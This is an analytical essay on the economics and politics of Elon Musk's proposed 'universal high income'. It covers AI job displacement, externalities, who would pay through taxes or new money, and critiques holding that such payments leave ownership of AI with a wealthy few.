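Hamilton doubts that AI will displace workers unusually fast. He says the mix of jobs has been changing since the country's founding, and he sees little evidence that AI is changing it faster than the Industrial Revolution did. Yet he objects strongly to how the government would compensate displaced workers. These positions are consistent because he argues that the companies should pay even if Musk's forecast came true. However, evidence that strengthens one of his claims does not necessarily strengthen the others.

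If AI replaces few workers, the claim about frightening forecasts becomes stronger, because AI leaders would be profiting from a false alarm. The complaint about existing wealth would change little, but the "own pocket" argument would lose most of its importance. Each displaced worker might still deserve compensation, but the total would be small, and most of the money from a universal income would go to people AI had not harmed. That might waste public money, but little of it would cover costs that companies had passed to the public.

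If AI replaces many workers, supporting them would cost enough that it matters who pays. But in that case the people who predicted mass job loss would have been right, and the public would have needed their warning even if they profited from giving it.

The claim about resistance falls in between. It depends on people expecting job losses, which they can do well before many occur. Governments could use the checks to calm a fear that later turned out to be exaggerated.

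Some employers say AI is already replacing people. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) cites news reports that technology companies laid off more than 100,000 workers in 2025, with AI given as a primary reason in more than half the cases. The payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary. But executives may prefer blaming AI to admitting they hired too many people, and these numbers are small compared with an American labor force of more than 160 million.

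Hamilton's comparison with the Industrial Revolution is also less comforting than he seems to intend. English textile workers smashed machines during that period. A technology that changes work no faster than steam power did could still ruin many people.

### Job loss and pollution

Hamilton calls the harm from AI a "negative externality", a cost that an activity imposes on people who are not party to it. The standard example is a factory whose smoke harms its neighbors. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010), an introduction for the International Monetary Fund, describes the problem as prices that do not fully capture costs. The factory pays for coal and labor but not for the harm to its neighbors, so it produces too much smoke. A tax equal to the damage would make the factory take that harm into account.

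Economists usually treat job loss from a better technology differently from pollution. *A Tale of Two Externalities*, an essay on a libertarian website, explains the distinction with a winery and a supermarket. If pollution damages the grapes, the winery makes less wine from the same land and labor. This is a technical externality, and it can justify a tax. When supermarkets install self-checkout machines, cashiers can work as well as before, but demand for their work falls, and so do their wages. This is a pecuniary externality, meaning it reaches people only through prices. The cashiers' loss is real, but stores and shoppers gain from it, and a government that prevented every such loss would also prevent most competition.

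Suppose a store pays a cashier $30,000 a year and replaces her with a machine that costs $20,000 a year. She finds another job that pays $25,000. She loses $5,000 a year and the store gains $10,000, so together they are $5,000 better off. A polluter may also save money, but nothing in the market ensures that its savings exceed the damage.

The result changes if the cashier never works again. She loses $30,000 and the store still gains only $10,000, so together they are $20,000 worse off, not counting the value she places on her free time. The usual reason for not treating job loss like pollution therefore depends on displaced workers finding other work. Hamilton expects them to find it, which weakens his own use of the word "externality". Musk's forecast that they won't makes it harder for him to dismiss the charge.

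Even when workers find new jobs, automation can harm third parties. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, accept that replacing labor is not an externality in itself but identify several possible spillovers. AI may reduce the value of the same skill in many occupations at once, leaving a displaced worker with no obvious occupation to move into. It may also reduce tax revenue just as more people need public support. On a salary of $60,000, an American worker and employer together pay $9,180 a year in Social Security and Medicare taxes. No such taxes are owed when an AI system does the same job, although the government may recover some of the money by taxing the employer's higher profits. This fiscal cost is the closest match to Hamilton's complaint that the companies are making the public pay for their effects.

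### Lost customers

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe another spillover, in which companies harm one another by laying off workers who are also their customers. They use a mathematical model to show how this harm could arise, but they do not measure whether it has.

Suppose a worker costs a firm $100 and an AI system can do the same work for $30, so replacing her saves the firm $70. She recovers $30 of her wage through a new job or other income and loses the other $70. She would have spent half of that, or $35, on the products of this firm and its competitors. If seven equal firms share the market, the one that replaced her loses only $5 in sales, while its rivals lose $30. The firm therefore gains $65 from replacing her, but all seven firms together gain only $35.

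In the model, each additional task is harder to automate than the last, so firms stop when the extra difficulty cancels out the benefit. With these numbers, firms acting separately would automate nearly twice as much as they would if they could agree on a limit, and they would all earn less as a result. More competitors would make the problem worse, because each firm would bear an even smaller part of the lost sales. A monopolist would bear all of the lost sales, so it would not automate too much in this sense.

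Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas then compare ways of helping the workers. A universal basic income raises everyone's spending by the same amount whether or not a firm replaces anyone, so it doesn't change the firm's incentive to automate. Severance pay does change it. A $20 payment would cut the firm's saving from $70 to $50 and the lost sales from $35 to $25, because the worker would spend half the payment on the same firms' products. The gap between what the firms do separately and what would be best for them jointly would shrink by about 29%. A tax on each automated task could close the gap.

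This gives the "own pocket" argument an economic justification that Hamilton does not mention. A company that has to pay the people it replaces will replace fewer of them, and federal checks do not have that effect. But the model again depends on workers' wage losses lasting. If new jobs fully replaced the lost wages, there would be no excess automation to correct, and if they paid more than the old jobs, firms would automate too little.

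### Who owes the displaced

People who lose their jobs to a better technology can have a good claim to help even if economists find no externality. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models an economy in which AI raises total output but lowers the wages of workers it can replace. In that economy, the government can tax some of the gains and leave every group of workers better off. In the cashier example, the store could pay her the missing $5,000 and still be $5,000 ahead, so it is hard to tell her that she should accept the loss for the sake of progress.

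*A Tale of Two Externalities* rejects this reasoning, arguing that nobody has a right to a particular level of future income and that businesses would use such a right to block their competitors. But the essay concedes that economics cannot determine which rights people should have, and leaves that question to moral philosophy. The economists' distinction therefore does not refute Hamilton's belief that those who take jobs away should answer for it.

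It is less clear which company should pay. Hamilton addresses the people who "created the technology", which in Musk's case means Tesla or xAI. But if a warehouse replaces its packers with Optimus robots, Tesla does not employ those packers. The warehouse made the decision and keeps the savings in wages. In the model of lost customers, too, the payment works because it comes from the employer. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, by contrast, the money comes from other workers, whose wages rise because their skills complement AI.

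Even if the right company were identified, someone would have to work out how many jobs AI had removed. Faivre and Cen warn that displacement is hard to distinguish from ordinary productivity growth, or from AI that helps people do their existing jobs. A company that stops hiring junior staff may never dismiss anyone, so it would have no displaced worker to send a check to.

Congress could avoid some of these difficulties by taxing AI companies to fund federal payments. Hamilton treats the government's money and the companies' money as alternatives, but under such a tax the companies' money would fund the government's payments, even if the companies passed part of the tax on to their customers. The tax might also be popular, since 59% of voters in a poll by the progressive group Data for Progress supported taxing AI companies to fund a universal basic income, and 74% supported taxing them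 to fund a job training program.

People who don't object to government handouts also worry about who pays. LPE Project, writing from the left, argues that technology leaders' version of basic income would make the state "a subsidy mechanism that absorbs the social costs of automation". It accepts that the income could still help displaced workers, whereas Hamilton sees little good in it.

### Whether payments would reduce resistance

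If a basic income doesn't change each firm's incentive to automate, it could speed up automation mainly by making voters less inclined to restrict it. Hamilton offers no evidence for this, but governments have tried a similar approach to trade, compensating workers hurt by imports in the hope that voters will accept open markets.

The main American example is Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal program of training and income support for workers who lose their jobs to foreign competition. In *The Politics of Trade Adjustment Versus Trade Protection*, Kim and Pelc compared US counties' demands for protection from imports. Counties whose workers had successfully applied for assistance made fewer demands than others that had suffered similar trade shocks. The pattern also held within the steel industry, which often seeks duties on foreign goods. This is probably the best support for Hamilton's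 claim, though the counties that received assistance may have differed from the rest in other ways.

Beliefs about compensation seem to matter too. In a survey by the Harvard economist Stantcheva, people who thought redistribution could help those hurt by trade did not oppose free trade, even when convinced that it would hurt some people. But a promise may not work for long. Balcazar and Lee (2024), in *Bureaucratic Constraints on Embedded Liberalism*, argue that when officials are slow to deliver trade assistance, people lose confidence in the government's protection and support open markets less. By that standard, Musk's proposal is an especially weak promise because it is vague.

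The research on automation is less favorable to Hamilton. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024, randomly assigning them to read one of three invented political statements about automation and AI, or none. Among those who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. A pessimistic statement, which predicted job losses and promised to protect workers, raised demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points. An optimistic statement about productivity and new jobs lowered it by 2.6 points.

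AI companies that wanted to avoid regulation would therefore do better to promise new jobs than to predict mass unemployment. This counts against Hamilton's suspicion of frightening forecasts, at least on regulation, though investors may react differently.

The experiment also included a balanced statement that described both benefits and losses and promised to promote AI while protecting workers. Of the three statements, this is probably the closest to Musk's combination of lost jobs, abundance and checks. It raised demand for intervention by 4.0 points. But among people who read either the balanced or the optimistic statement, willingness to sign a petition on the subject was about 3 points lower than the 45% among those who read nothing. A reassuring message may therefore leave people wanting government action but slightly less likely to campaign for it. The effect is small, only about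 3% of all participants went on to sign a petition, and nobody in the study received or expected a payment.

People who fear for their jobs seem to want limits on technology as well as money. Churchill, Vromen and Ruppanner surveyed 1,035 Australians and found that those concerned about displacement supported a basic income, taxes on technology companies and more training. If the checks were a substitute for controlling the companies, these people might be expected to choose between them. Battiston and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anelli and colleagues showed workers videos of AI performing the main task of their occupation. The videos affected support for automation taxes and AI regulation but not for ordinary redistribution.

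An older American experiment suggests there may once have been little resistance to reduce. Ladreit (2022), in *Automation and Public Policy Preferences*, found that reading a story about automation did not increase support for government intervention, partly because people thought firms were justified in automating. The 2024 results might differ because chatbots had arrived, or because people read different texts.

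Payments may also fail to address part of what makes people angry. *What is Work For?* (2026), a study based on surveys in Denmark, India, the United Kingdom and the United States, discusses the theory that workers exposed to automation turn to populist parties because they have lost status, which income transfers may not restore. In its British data, some groups who expected AI to take their jobs became more favorable to redistribution, including workers who cared most about status. The shift was modest, at 0.12 standard deviations among those who valued community at work. Payments might satisfy these workers' wish for redistribution without ending their resentment of automation.

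None of these studies tested a payment large enough to replace a salary, and a high income might win over people whom a training voucher would not. The trade evidence makes Hamilton's claim plausible, but the automation surveys give little reason to think that checks would end demands for regulation.

Less resistance would not necessarily be bad. If people oppose robots because they fear poverty, and the checks remove that danger, they have a good reason to change their minds. Their acceptance becomes a problem if automation then moves too fast for other reasons. In *Inefficient Automation*, Beraja and Zorzi (2022) model workers who need time to find new jobs and cannot borrow enough to live on in the meantime, and conclude that firms automate too quickly because they ignore this hardship. In their model, slowing automation raises welfare by 4%, and it still brings important gains when the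 government provides generous social insurance. A public that stopped resisting because of the checks could give up those gains. Severance pay from employers might reduce resistance too, but it would also give employers a reason to automate more slowly.

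## The Washington Post's critics: who would pay for a high income

In May 2026 the Washington Post published an article on technology leaders who want public payments for people whose work AI takes over. AINauten's *Tech elites tout 'universal high income'* seems to repeat the article's headline, which continues "Just don't ask them who's paying." Slashdot's *Tech CEOs Call for a Universal Basic Income* quotes the article at length, including two replies to Musk.

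Scott Santens, a longtime campaigner for basic income who runs the Income to Support All Foundation, called Musk's post "a marketing tactic". In Santens's view, Musk is developing products that could put many people out of work and wants to keep those people from getting angry, so he tells them they will still have money.

The other came from Jesse Rothstein, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, and a former chief economist at the US Department of Labor. He said the only way to pay for a basic income was to "massively tax those enormously rich people who own the UBI machines". Although Musk had not advocated such a tax, Rothstein said it was "a nice surprise" to hear him advocating for that.

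If Rothstein is right about the funding, the checks could cost Musk much of his wealth. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to tax billionaires' wealth, and Fortune reports that a 5% annual wealth tax would raise $4.4 trillion over a decade. Such a tax would take $55 billion in the first year from the $1.1 trillion that Musk had in June, and 40% of it over ten years if his fortune did not grow. Musk would be unlikely to back checks funded this way to enrich himself, so the charge that they serve him depends on someone else paying for them.

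### Santens on the word "high"

Santens had made a fuller case against Musk two years earlier in *Universal Basic Income or Universal High Income?*, which argued that insisting on a "high" income postpones tax increases. Santens thinks the United States could already pay every adult $15,000 a year and every child $5,000, partly by raising taxes on Musk and other billionaires, and that this would almost abolish poverty. A six-figure income for everyone is impossible today, so in Santens's view anyone who insists on a high income is asking the country to wait. Santens sums up the message as "Don't tax him more now."

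This explains well why someone who sells robots might prefer a large promise to a small one. It also fits Musk's forecast about inflation, which can only come true once robots have raised output. But the evidence is circumstantial, because someone who sincerely expected abundance would also talk about a high income and might also consider taxes irrelevant. In April, Musk recommended the checks without saying they should wait.

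### The size of the bill

Rothstein and the economist Hilary Hoynes estimated in 2019 that paying American adults $12,000 a year "would require nearly doubling federal tax revenues". Robert Greenstein, while president of the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, put the cost of a basic income at $3 trillion a year, close to all the tax the federal government then collected, according to Slashdot's *The Case Against a Universal Basic Income*.

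The same $12,000 payments would now cost a smaller share of federal revenue, about 62%, because revenue has risen with prices and wages. But each check would have to be roughly $15,000 to buy what $12,000 bought in 2019, and payments of that size would cost nearly 80% of revenue.

Musk has never said how much he means by "high". The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, a longtime Musk ally, has used $3,000 a month as an example, according to Particle's *Musk's 'Universal High Income' Idea Draws Fresh Scrutiny Over Funding and Jobs*. A payment of $50,000 a year would still be less than a typical full-time worker earns.

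| Yearly payment per adult | Total cost per year | Compared with federal revenue | Share of US output |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12,000 | $3.2 trillion | 62% | 10% |
| $36,000 | $9.7 trillion | 187% | 31% |
| $50,000 | $13.5 trillion | 260% | 44% |

The table assumes 270 million adults, federal revenue of $5.2 trillion and economic output of $31 trillion, all rounded from official figures for 2025 and early 2026. It includes nothing for children and assumes that no existing program ends.

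These are gross costs, which overstate the burden because most people would pay tax toward the checks as well as receive one. Suppose three adults earn $20,000, $60,000 and $160,000, and each receives $12,000. A 15% tax on their earnings raises the necessary $36,000. The lowest earner pays $3,000 and gains $9,000 overall, the middle earner pays $9,000 and gains $3,000, and the highest earner pays $24,000 and loses $12,000. The net transfer is only $12,000, from the highest earner to the other two. Santens uses this reasoning to defend payments to billionaires in *The Universality Argument for Basic Income*, arguing that it is simpler to pay everybody and take more back from the rich than to test everyone's income first.

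The same distinction explains why Widerquist and Rossbach estimate the cost of ending official poverty at only 2.67% of output. Sending every adult a check at the poverty line would have a gross cost of about 13% of output, so their figure must be a net cost.

The gross cost still matters because it determines tax rates. If the three adults received $50,000 each, the tax on their earnings would have to be 62.5%, and the highest earner would keep $60,000 of $160,000, plus the check. Santens shares this worry and guesses that a workable basic income is around a quarter of output per person, or perhaps a third, because a larger one would leave too little to reward the work people still have to do. He expects the limit to rise as machines do more of that work.

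A check of $50,000 is well above his range in today's economy. If output doubled, the same check would take 22% of it, and if output grew tenfold, about 4%. Sanyal's warning that a high income would bankrupt any government is therefore sound for 2026 but much weaker for the economy Musk expects. A richer country could afford the checks, but it would still have to get the money from somebody.

### Where different taxes would fall

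The person who pays a tax to the government doesn't always bear its cost. Economists call the final burden the tax's incidence, and Musk's share of it would depend heavily on which tax Congress chose.

A broad income tax would fall mainly on wages, which make up most of the income Americans report. Raising the rate by ten percentage points would cost Musk $5,408 a year on his SpaceX salary but nothing on the rising value of his shares, because the government does not count that gain as income until he sells.

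His pay awards are different, since he owes income tax on the profit when he uses stock options. He told The Economist that he pays about 45% on them, according to Webull's *Elon Musk Says Taxes Could Wipe Out Three-Quarters of His Wealth*. His 2018 options let him buy 304 million Tesla shares at about $23 each. At Tesla's closing price of $424.76 on 3 December 2026, the profit would be about $122 billion, so ten extra points of income tax would cost him about $12 billion if he has not used the options yet. He would pay that once, while a nurse would pay the extra ten points every year.

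This would change as machines replaced workers. If hardly anyone earned a wage, nearly all taxable income would go to the owners of companies, land and machines, so an ordinary income tax would become a tax on owners even if Congress had not designed it that way. Rothstein's "only way" is too strong for 2026, when Congress could still fund a modest basic income from ordinary taxes. In the jobless economy that Musk predicts, the claim would be close to true if the money had to come from taxes.

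A tax on AI profits would reach Musk sooner, through the share prices of Tesla and SpaceX, but who bears it depends on its design. Suppose Tesla rents out a robot for $20,000 a year and spends $12,000 building and running it, which leaves a profit of $8,000. A 25% tax on profit takes $2,000. Tesla cannot recover this by raising the rent, because if a higher rent had been more profitable, it would already have charged one. The shareholders bear the tax, at least until it discourages investment in more robot factories.

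A flat tax of $2,000 on each robot would raise the same amount at first. But it would make every robot more expensive to supply, and Tesla would probably pass part of the cost on to its customers. Shoppers and small businesses could therefore end up paying some of the bill that Hamilton wants the companies to pay.

A tax on wealth is the hardest of these to pass on, and it would hit Musk the most, but at present it would raise far too little. The $4.4 trillion over a decade comes to about $1,630 a year for each adult. Even if Musk could cash in his entire June fortune without lowering the price of his shares, the money would pay for $12,000 checks for only about four months. Taxes on the owners of AI could fund a high income only after the machines had greatly increased what there was to tax.

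By then the owners might refuse to pay. The economist Ioana Marinescu fears that the winners from AI will ask, "Well, why do we have to pay for all these people's problems?" She added that nobody yet knows exactly who will win and lose, Rogelberg reported. This could be a reason to pass the tax early, while many investors still don't know whether they will pay it or benefit from it.

Some of Musk's peers accept that politics could prevent the gains from being shared. In July the investor Vinod Khosla, who also has a large financial stake in AI, qualified Musk's claim that money won't matter in 2036 by adding "only if the politics permits this great abundance" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*). Khosla has proposed a basic income himself and warns that without active policy, AI could enrich a small elite and leave everyone else insecure.

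### Musk's own statements on funding

In his best-known statements on the universal high income, from the April post to his interviews that summer, Musk does not name a tax to fund it. He came closest in July, when he said he was fine with paying "trillions in tax" and that large-scale redistribution might be necessary, according to The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*.

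That is a remarkable thing for a man worth about a trillion dollars to say. But agreeing to pay a tax bill is different from proposing a tax, and he may have been thinking of existing taxes on a much larger future fortune. In the same interview he argued that money would be irrelevant in ten years. He said governments should therefore simply "issue people cheques", because falling prices would be a bigger problem than rising ones.

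Musk has discussed a tax on billionaires as a way to pay off the national debt, and Fortune agrees that it would fail to do so. That is an odd test for a tax whose supporters mainly want to share wealth more widely. Other AI leaders have been more specific. *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, naming taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax as ways to fund a basic income. Axios reports that OpenAI has proposed taxes on AI-driven returns.

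Some coverage of Musk suggests a tax that he did not mention. *Elon Musk Predicts Universal High Income And Deflation* (2026), a news article reposted on QOSHE, suggests that governments might fund the payments partly through taxes on companies' AI profits. The article does not attribute this idea to Musk.

Musk's remarks suggest that newly created money would fund the payments. "We're basically just issuing money to people," he said in a video clip that spread on X on the day of his April post. He gave his usual reason, that output would outgrow the money supply, and repeated it on X in June, when he recommended sending people money directly from the Treasury, according to The American Bazaar's *Musk proposes direct Treasury payments to Americans* (2026).

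Musk's repeated references to the money supply are better evidence than the mention of the Treasury, which proves little because Social Security checks also come from there. If taxes covered the whole cost, they would take as many dollars out of people's accounts as the checks put in, and he would have little reason to compare output with the amount of money.

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, would have to create the money, but the law does not let it lend directly to the Treasury. Congress could change the law, or the Treasury could sell bonds to investors and the Federal Reserve could then buy them. This would have much the same effect as a direct loan for as long as the Federal Reserve kept the bonds.

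### How new money pays for things

Economists describe the link between money and prices with the equation MV = PY. M is the amount of money, and V is its velocity, the number of times a year the average dollar buys newly produced goods and services. P is the average price, and Y is the quantity produced. Both sides measure the same total spending, so the equation is true by definition. It is useful for forecasting only with an added assumption about velocity. If V does not change, prices stay level when M and Y grow at the same rate.

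In the April clip, Musk described deflation as "just the ratio" of output to money. This leaves out velocity, which might rise if the checks went to people who spent them quickly. Prices could then go up even if money and output grew at the same rate.

Suppose, though, that velocity is constant. A small economy has $100, and people spend each dollar once a year, buying 100 loaves of bread at $1 each. Robots then double the output to 200 loaves. If the government does nothing, the price falls to 50 cents and the $100 buys all 200 loaves.

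Now suppose the government creates another $100 and gives it away in checks. Money and output have both doubled, so the price stays at $1. The people who received the checks buy 100 loaves, and the people who held the original $100 buy the other 100. Nobody has paid a tax, but the holders of the original money have paid for the checks by missing out on a price cut that would have let them buy all 200 loaves.

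The owner of the robots has lost nothing and pays no new tax. If he sells the extra 100 loaves, he takes in $50 without the checks, at 50 cents a loaf, or $100 with them, at $1 a loaf. Either way, he can buy 100 loaves with the money.

In the real economy, anyone with money in a bank account, a bond, or a pension fixed in dollars would miss out. Borrowers would do better than if prices fell, since falling prices make a fixed debt harder to repay. The largest borrower is the federal government. Fortune reported in December 2025 that Musk called its debt "insanely high" and said only AI and robotics could solve the problem, although he also expected them to bring deflation, which would make the debt harder to repay.

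Musk would bear very little of this cost. When Diamandis asked about his trillion dollars, Musk said "it's not, like, sitting in the bank account" but was a share of the companies he had built. A person with $50,000 in savings and no stock could lose a larger fraction of their wealth than he would. The critics' case is strongest if new money funds the checks, because Musk's companies could then sell robots without paying any of the cost of supporting the workers those robots replaced.

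People who hold money might have little reason to complain. They did nothing to produce the extra goods, and the Federal Reserve already keeps prices from falling when it aims for 2% inflation in a growing economy. The poorest Americans have little in the bank and would receive far more from the checks than they would give up. Creating money could be a fair way to share the gains from robots, but only while output kept up with the new money.

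### How fast the economy would have to grow

The amount of new money that output can absorb depends on how much money already exists. M2, a broad measure of US money that covers cash, most bank deposits and similar savings, is about $23 trillion. Suppose that velocity and prices stay constant, new money funds the checks in full, and banks do not add to the money supply through their own lending.

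Checks of $12,000 would add $3.24 trillion to the money supply in the first year, an increase of 14%, and output would have to grow by the same percentage. The second year's checks would require growth of only 12%, because the same $3.24 trillion would be added to a larger money supply. Over ten years, output would have to grow by an average of about 9% a year.

Checks of $50,000 would require the economy to grow 59% in the first year, 37% in the second, and an average of about 21% a year over ten years. If the checks grew with output, so that people kept the same share of a richer economy, the economy would have to grow 59% every year.

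The US economy normally grows by 2% to 3% a year. At 2.5%, new money could fund a payment of about $2,100 to each adult. This estimate is high because banks create most new money when they make loans. If their lending added 4% to the money supply each year, the $12,000 checks would require economic growth of 18% in the first year instead of 14%.

Musk expects far more than 2.5%, and his projections for Optimus start at a tenfold increase. If US output grew tenfold in ten years, at a steady 26% a year, the $50,000 checks would raise prices at first, but prices would later fall. After three years, the money supply would be 2.8 times its starting level while output would only have doubled, so prices would be about 38% higher than at the start. After ten years, output would have grown more than the money supply, and prices would be 31% lower than at the start.

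A government could avoid the early inflation by starting with a smaller payment. With growth of 26%, new money could fund about $22,000 per adult in the first year, and the payment could rise with output. So Musk's arithmetic works if his forecast is right and the payments follow the growth. If Congress set the amount first and the growth came late, savers would pay through higher prices.

### Taxes to hold prices down

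Widerquist doubts that growth could do this "year-after-year-after-year". He expects the government will eventually have to offset the extra spending of people who gain from the income by discouraging wealthier people from spending, and he considers a well-targeted tax the best tool. He wants the tax to keep the income from pushing up prices, whereas Rothstein wants it to raise the money.

If the economy grew 5% a year, twice the usual American rate, it could absorb $1.15 trillion of new money in the first year. The $12,000 checks would cost $3.24 trillion. To keep prices level, the government would have to take back the remaining $2.09 trillion, or 65% of the cost, mostly through taxes, so Congress would again have to decide whom to tax.

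In choosing whom to tax, the government would have to weigh fairness against holding down prices. If it takes $100 from a family that spends nearly everything it earns, the family buys almost $100 less. If it takes $100 from Musk, he probably buys nothing less, so the tax does little to hold prices down. The top 20%, the widest group Widerquist has in mind, includes many households that would cut their spending if their taxes rose. A tax on the owners of robots alone would restrain prices mainly if it led their companies to spend less on factories and data centers. That would also slow the growth in output that the checks depend on.

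## The older argument that payments leave ownership untouched

The disputes over taxes and new money concern who would pay for Musk's checks. Critics of basic income have an older complaint, that even if the owners of AI paid generously, they would still own the machines.

This complaint is older than Musk's public support for the idea. In January 2015, Schneider reported in Vice that the technology investor Albert Wenger wanted to test a basic income in Detroit. Wenger worried that the apps his company funded were displacing jobs, and asked how society could avoid splitting into those with wealth and those without.

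In February 2016, the technology writer Evgeny Morozov argued in The Guardian that Silicon Valley could help bring about a basic income by making users the owners of their data, according to BIEN. In May, Ben Tarnoff wrote in the same newspaper that technology leaders wanted to appease the public with a basic income while a wealthy few took the profits. He also thought they exaggerated the threat to jobs, BIEN reported. Both articles appeared before Musk told CNBC in November 2016 that a basic income was likely, so the charge did not begin as a reaction to him.

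Jathan Sadowski, who writes about the politics of technology, made the charge in another 2016 Guardian article, "Why Silicon Valley is embracing universal basic income". Lashinsky (2016), in *Silicon Valley's Fascination With Universal Basic Income*, quotes him asking whether the rich supported such programs while "protecting their positions in society". Sadowski suspected that companies in the so-called sharing economy wanted the government to top up their workers' low pay.

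He wanted basic income to accompany other programs for the poor, according to Ethics at Work's *Why Silicon Valley is Embracing Universal Basic Income*, a summary on a University of Notre Dame website. He argued that basic income alone would hide the symptoms of economic injustice without treating the causes.

"Welfare for capitalists" is a label for the suspicion that companies would benefit from money paid to the public. The label is accurate only if the companies get back more than they contribute.

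### Customers with no money

The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff explained how the companies might benefit. He had supported basic income until he gave a talk at Uber, where he accused the company of draining the taxi business. An employee suggested a basic income and asked, "Wouldn't that let us keep going?" In *Tech Firm's Push For Universal Basic Income Is Self-Serving*, an essay for the Los Angeles Times, Rushkoff (2017) concluded that the industry had noticed a flaw in its plans. If companies automated all the jobs, nobody would have the money to buy their services. Even the data Google collects would be worthless, because advertisers have no use for the habits of people who can't buy anything.

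The demand argument is that government payments let people who have lost their wages keep spending, and that the money returns to the companies' owners.

In 2017 Rushkoff's main objection was that Facebook, whose founder Mark Zuckerberg had spoken up for basic income, was trying hard to avoid the taxes that could fund it. Facebook could have met that objection by paying more tax. A year later, in *How Silicon Valley Came to Support Universal Basic Income*, Rushkoff (2018) no longer thought taxes were enough. He called basic income a "booby prize" and told readers to demand "not an allowance but assets". He suggested that, instead of paying an extra 10% in tax, a company like Uber could give a 10% stake to the people who do its work and another 10% to the towns that provide its roads.

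Truthdig's *The Oligarchs’ ‘Guaranteed Basic Income’ Scam* made a similar charge and named Musk among the oligarchs. It put his fortune at $20.8 billion, less than a fiftieth of what he had in June 2026.

### One firm, its customers and a tax

Rushkoff is right that much of the money would return to companies as sales. But those sales would make the companies' owners richer only if the profit from them exceeded what the owners had paid in tax.

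Suppose a firm pays $100 in tax, and the government gives the money to the workers the firm has replaced. They spend $50 on the firm's products and the rest elsewhere. The products cost $15 to make, so the firm earns back $35 in profit and is $65 worse off overall.

If the workers spent the whole $100 on its products, the firm would earn $70 and still lose $30, because it would in effect be giving the products away. Further rounds of spending could reduce the loss. If the $30 it spent on production went to people who also spent everything at the firm, it would earn another $21, then $6.30, and so on. But the total would only approach $100, so the firm could at best break even.

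The result changes when somebody else pays part of the bill:

| Part of the $100 that the firm pays | Extra profit from sales | Firm's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $35 | −$65 |
| $50 | $35 | −$15 |
| $35 | $35 | $0 |
| $10 | $35 | +$25 |
| $0 | $35 | +$35 |

The table's figures hold only if the other taxpayers would have bought nothing from the firm with that money. If they would have spent $30 of the $100 there, its sales rise by only $20 and its profit by $14. If they would have spent $50, as the replaced workers do, the firm gains nothing. Taxing nurses to pay former cashiers therefore adds little to a supermarket's profit, since both groups buy groceries.

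The firm gains most when the money comes from people who would have saved it, or when the government creates it. To gain, the firm also needs idle machines or unsold goods. In the earlier bread example, every loaf would have sold anyway, so new money did not make the robots' owner better off.

Rushkoff's 2018 essay overstates its case by claiming that capital would accumulate at the top whether the government printed the money or taxed corporate profits. Printing money could have that effect, but taxing the companies' profits would leave their owners poorer. His complaint about Facebook is stronger, because a company that supports the payments but avoids the taxes can gain customers at other people's expense.

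The same arithmetic explains why a company would rather have the government make the payments than make them itself. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show that no firm in their model would choose to share its profits with workers. If there were seven firms and workers spent half their income on those firms' products, a firm that gave workers a dollar would get back about seven cents. Its six rivals would collect about 43 cents between them, and the workers would spend the other 50 cents elsewhere. If all seven firms had to give away a dollar, each would still lose 50 cents, compared with about 93 cents for a firm that gave alone.

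The owners may not need these customers as much as Rushkoff thinks, because owners can spend money too. In the model's earlier example, replacing a worker saves a firm $70 and costs the industry $35 in sales. If owners spent half of the $70 on the industry's products, they would replace the lost sales. This is unlikely for groceries or family cars, since a billionaire can use only so many. But an economy could shift toward making what rich people and other companies want to buy. Tesla depends on households to buy its cars, but it expects to sell its first robots for industrial work.

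### What the owners would keep

The argument about ownership doesn't depend on the companies profiting from the payments. Fouksman and Klein (2019) developed it in *Radical transformation or technological intervention*, published in the journal World Development. They ask why technology leaders who say they would share their wealth through a basic income don't share it through better pay. They report that in 2016, Silicon Valley technology companies paid their own employees an average of $113,000 a year, while the subcontracted workers who cleaned, cooked and drove for them averaged $19,900.

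Musk is their clearest example. They write that he fought a union at Tesla while supporting basic income, and that he responded to complaints about injuries, low wages and long hours partly by offering more company parties and frozen yogurt.

Fouksman and Klein also distinguish between a gift and a rightful share. Technology companies profit from publicly funded research, public infrastructure and data that their users generate. If the public helped to create this wealth, a basic income returns something people already have a claim to, whereas recipients of a gift from the rich can only be grateful. Thomas Paine argued in the 1790s that landowners owed everyone compensation for taking land that had once belonged to all.

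Musk's proposed checks could fit either description. He has not said that people are entitled to part of what the robots produce, but checks authorized by Congress would hardly be a personal gift from him.

"Silicon Valley Socialism," a commentary by Noreena Hertz (2026), applied the ownership argument to the universal high income itself. It is also the source of her remark about an income too small to challenge those in power. She wrote it for the opinion service Project Syndicate, and an Ethiopian newspaper had printed it by 3 January, more than three months before Musk's April post.

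In the Dhaka Courier, which also ran the commentary, she writes that technology leaders want governments to "socialize only the returns". The public would get some of the money, while a wealthy few kept the chips, models and platforms that produced it. She warns that people rarely give up part of their wealth voluntarily once they have secured it, so a promise to share later is unreliable.

Her main example is Sam Altman's American Equity Fund, which would tax large companies and private land at 2.5% a year and pay every adult a dividend. This example is weaker than she suggests, because Altman's 2021 essay proposing the fund called for companies to pay the tax in shares, which would have given the public some ownership as well as income. Her description fits Musk's post better, since the post mentions only checks.

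Hertz also asks who would pay people in countries without leading AI companies. A factory in Bangladesh could replace its workers with American robots, and the profits would go to shareholders in the United States. Federal checks would not reach the Bangladeshi workers. Hertz proposes an international fund, financed by a levy on the largest AI and cloud companies, but expects it to be politically difficult.

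Ava Liu, the legal scholar who wrote the LPE Project essay, is more concerned with who decides what to automate. She argues that stores installed self-checkout machines because executives wanted to cut labor costs by shifting work to customers. When technology leaders treat job losses as inevitable and offer a payment, the public discusses the size of the payment and lets companies decide what to automate. She would give workers more say through unions and employee ownership.

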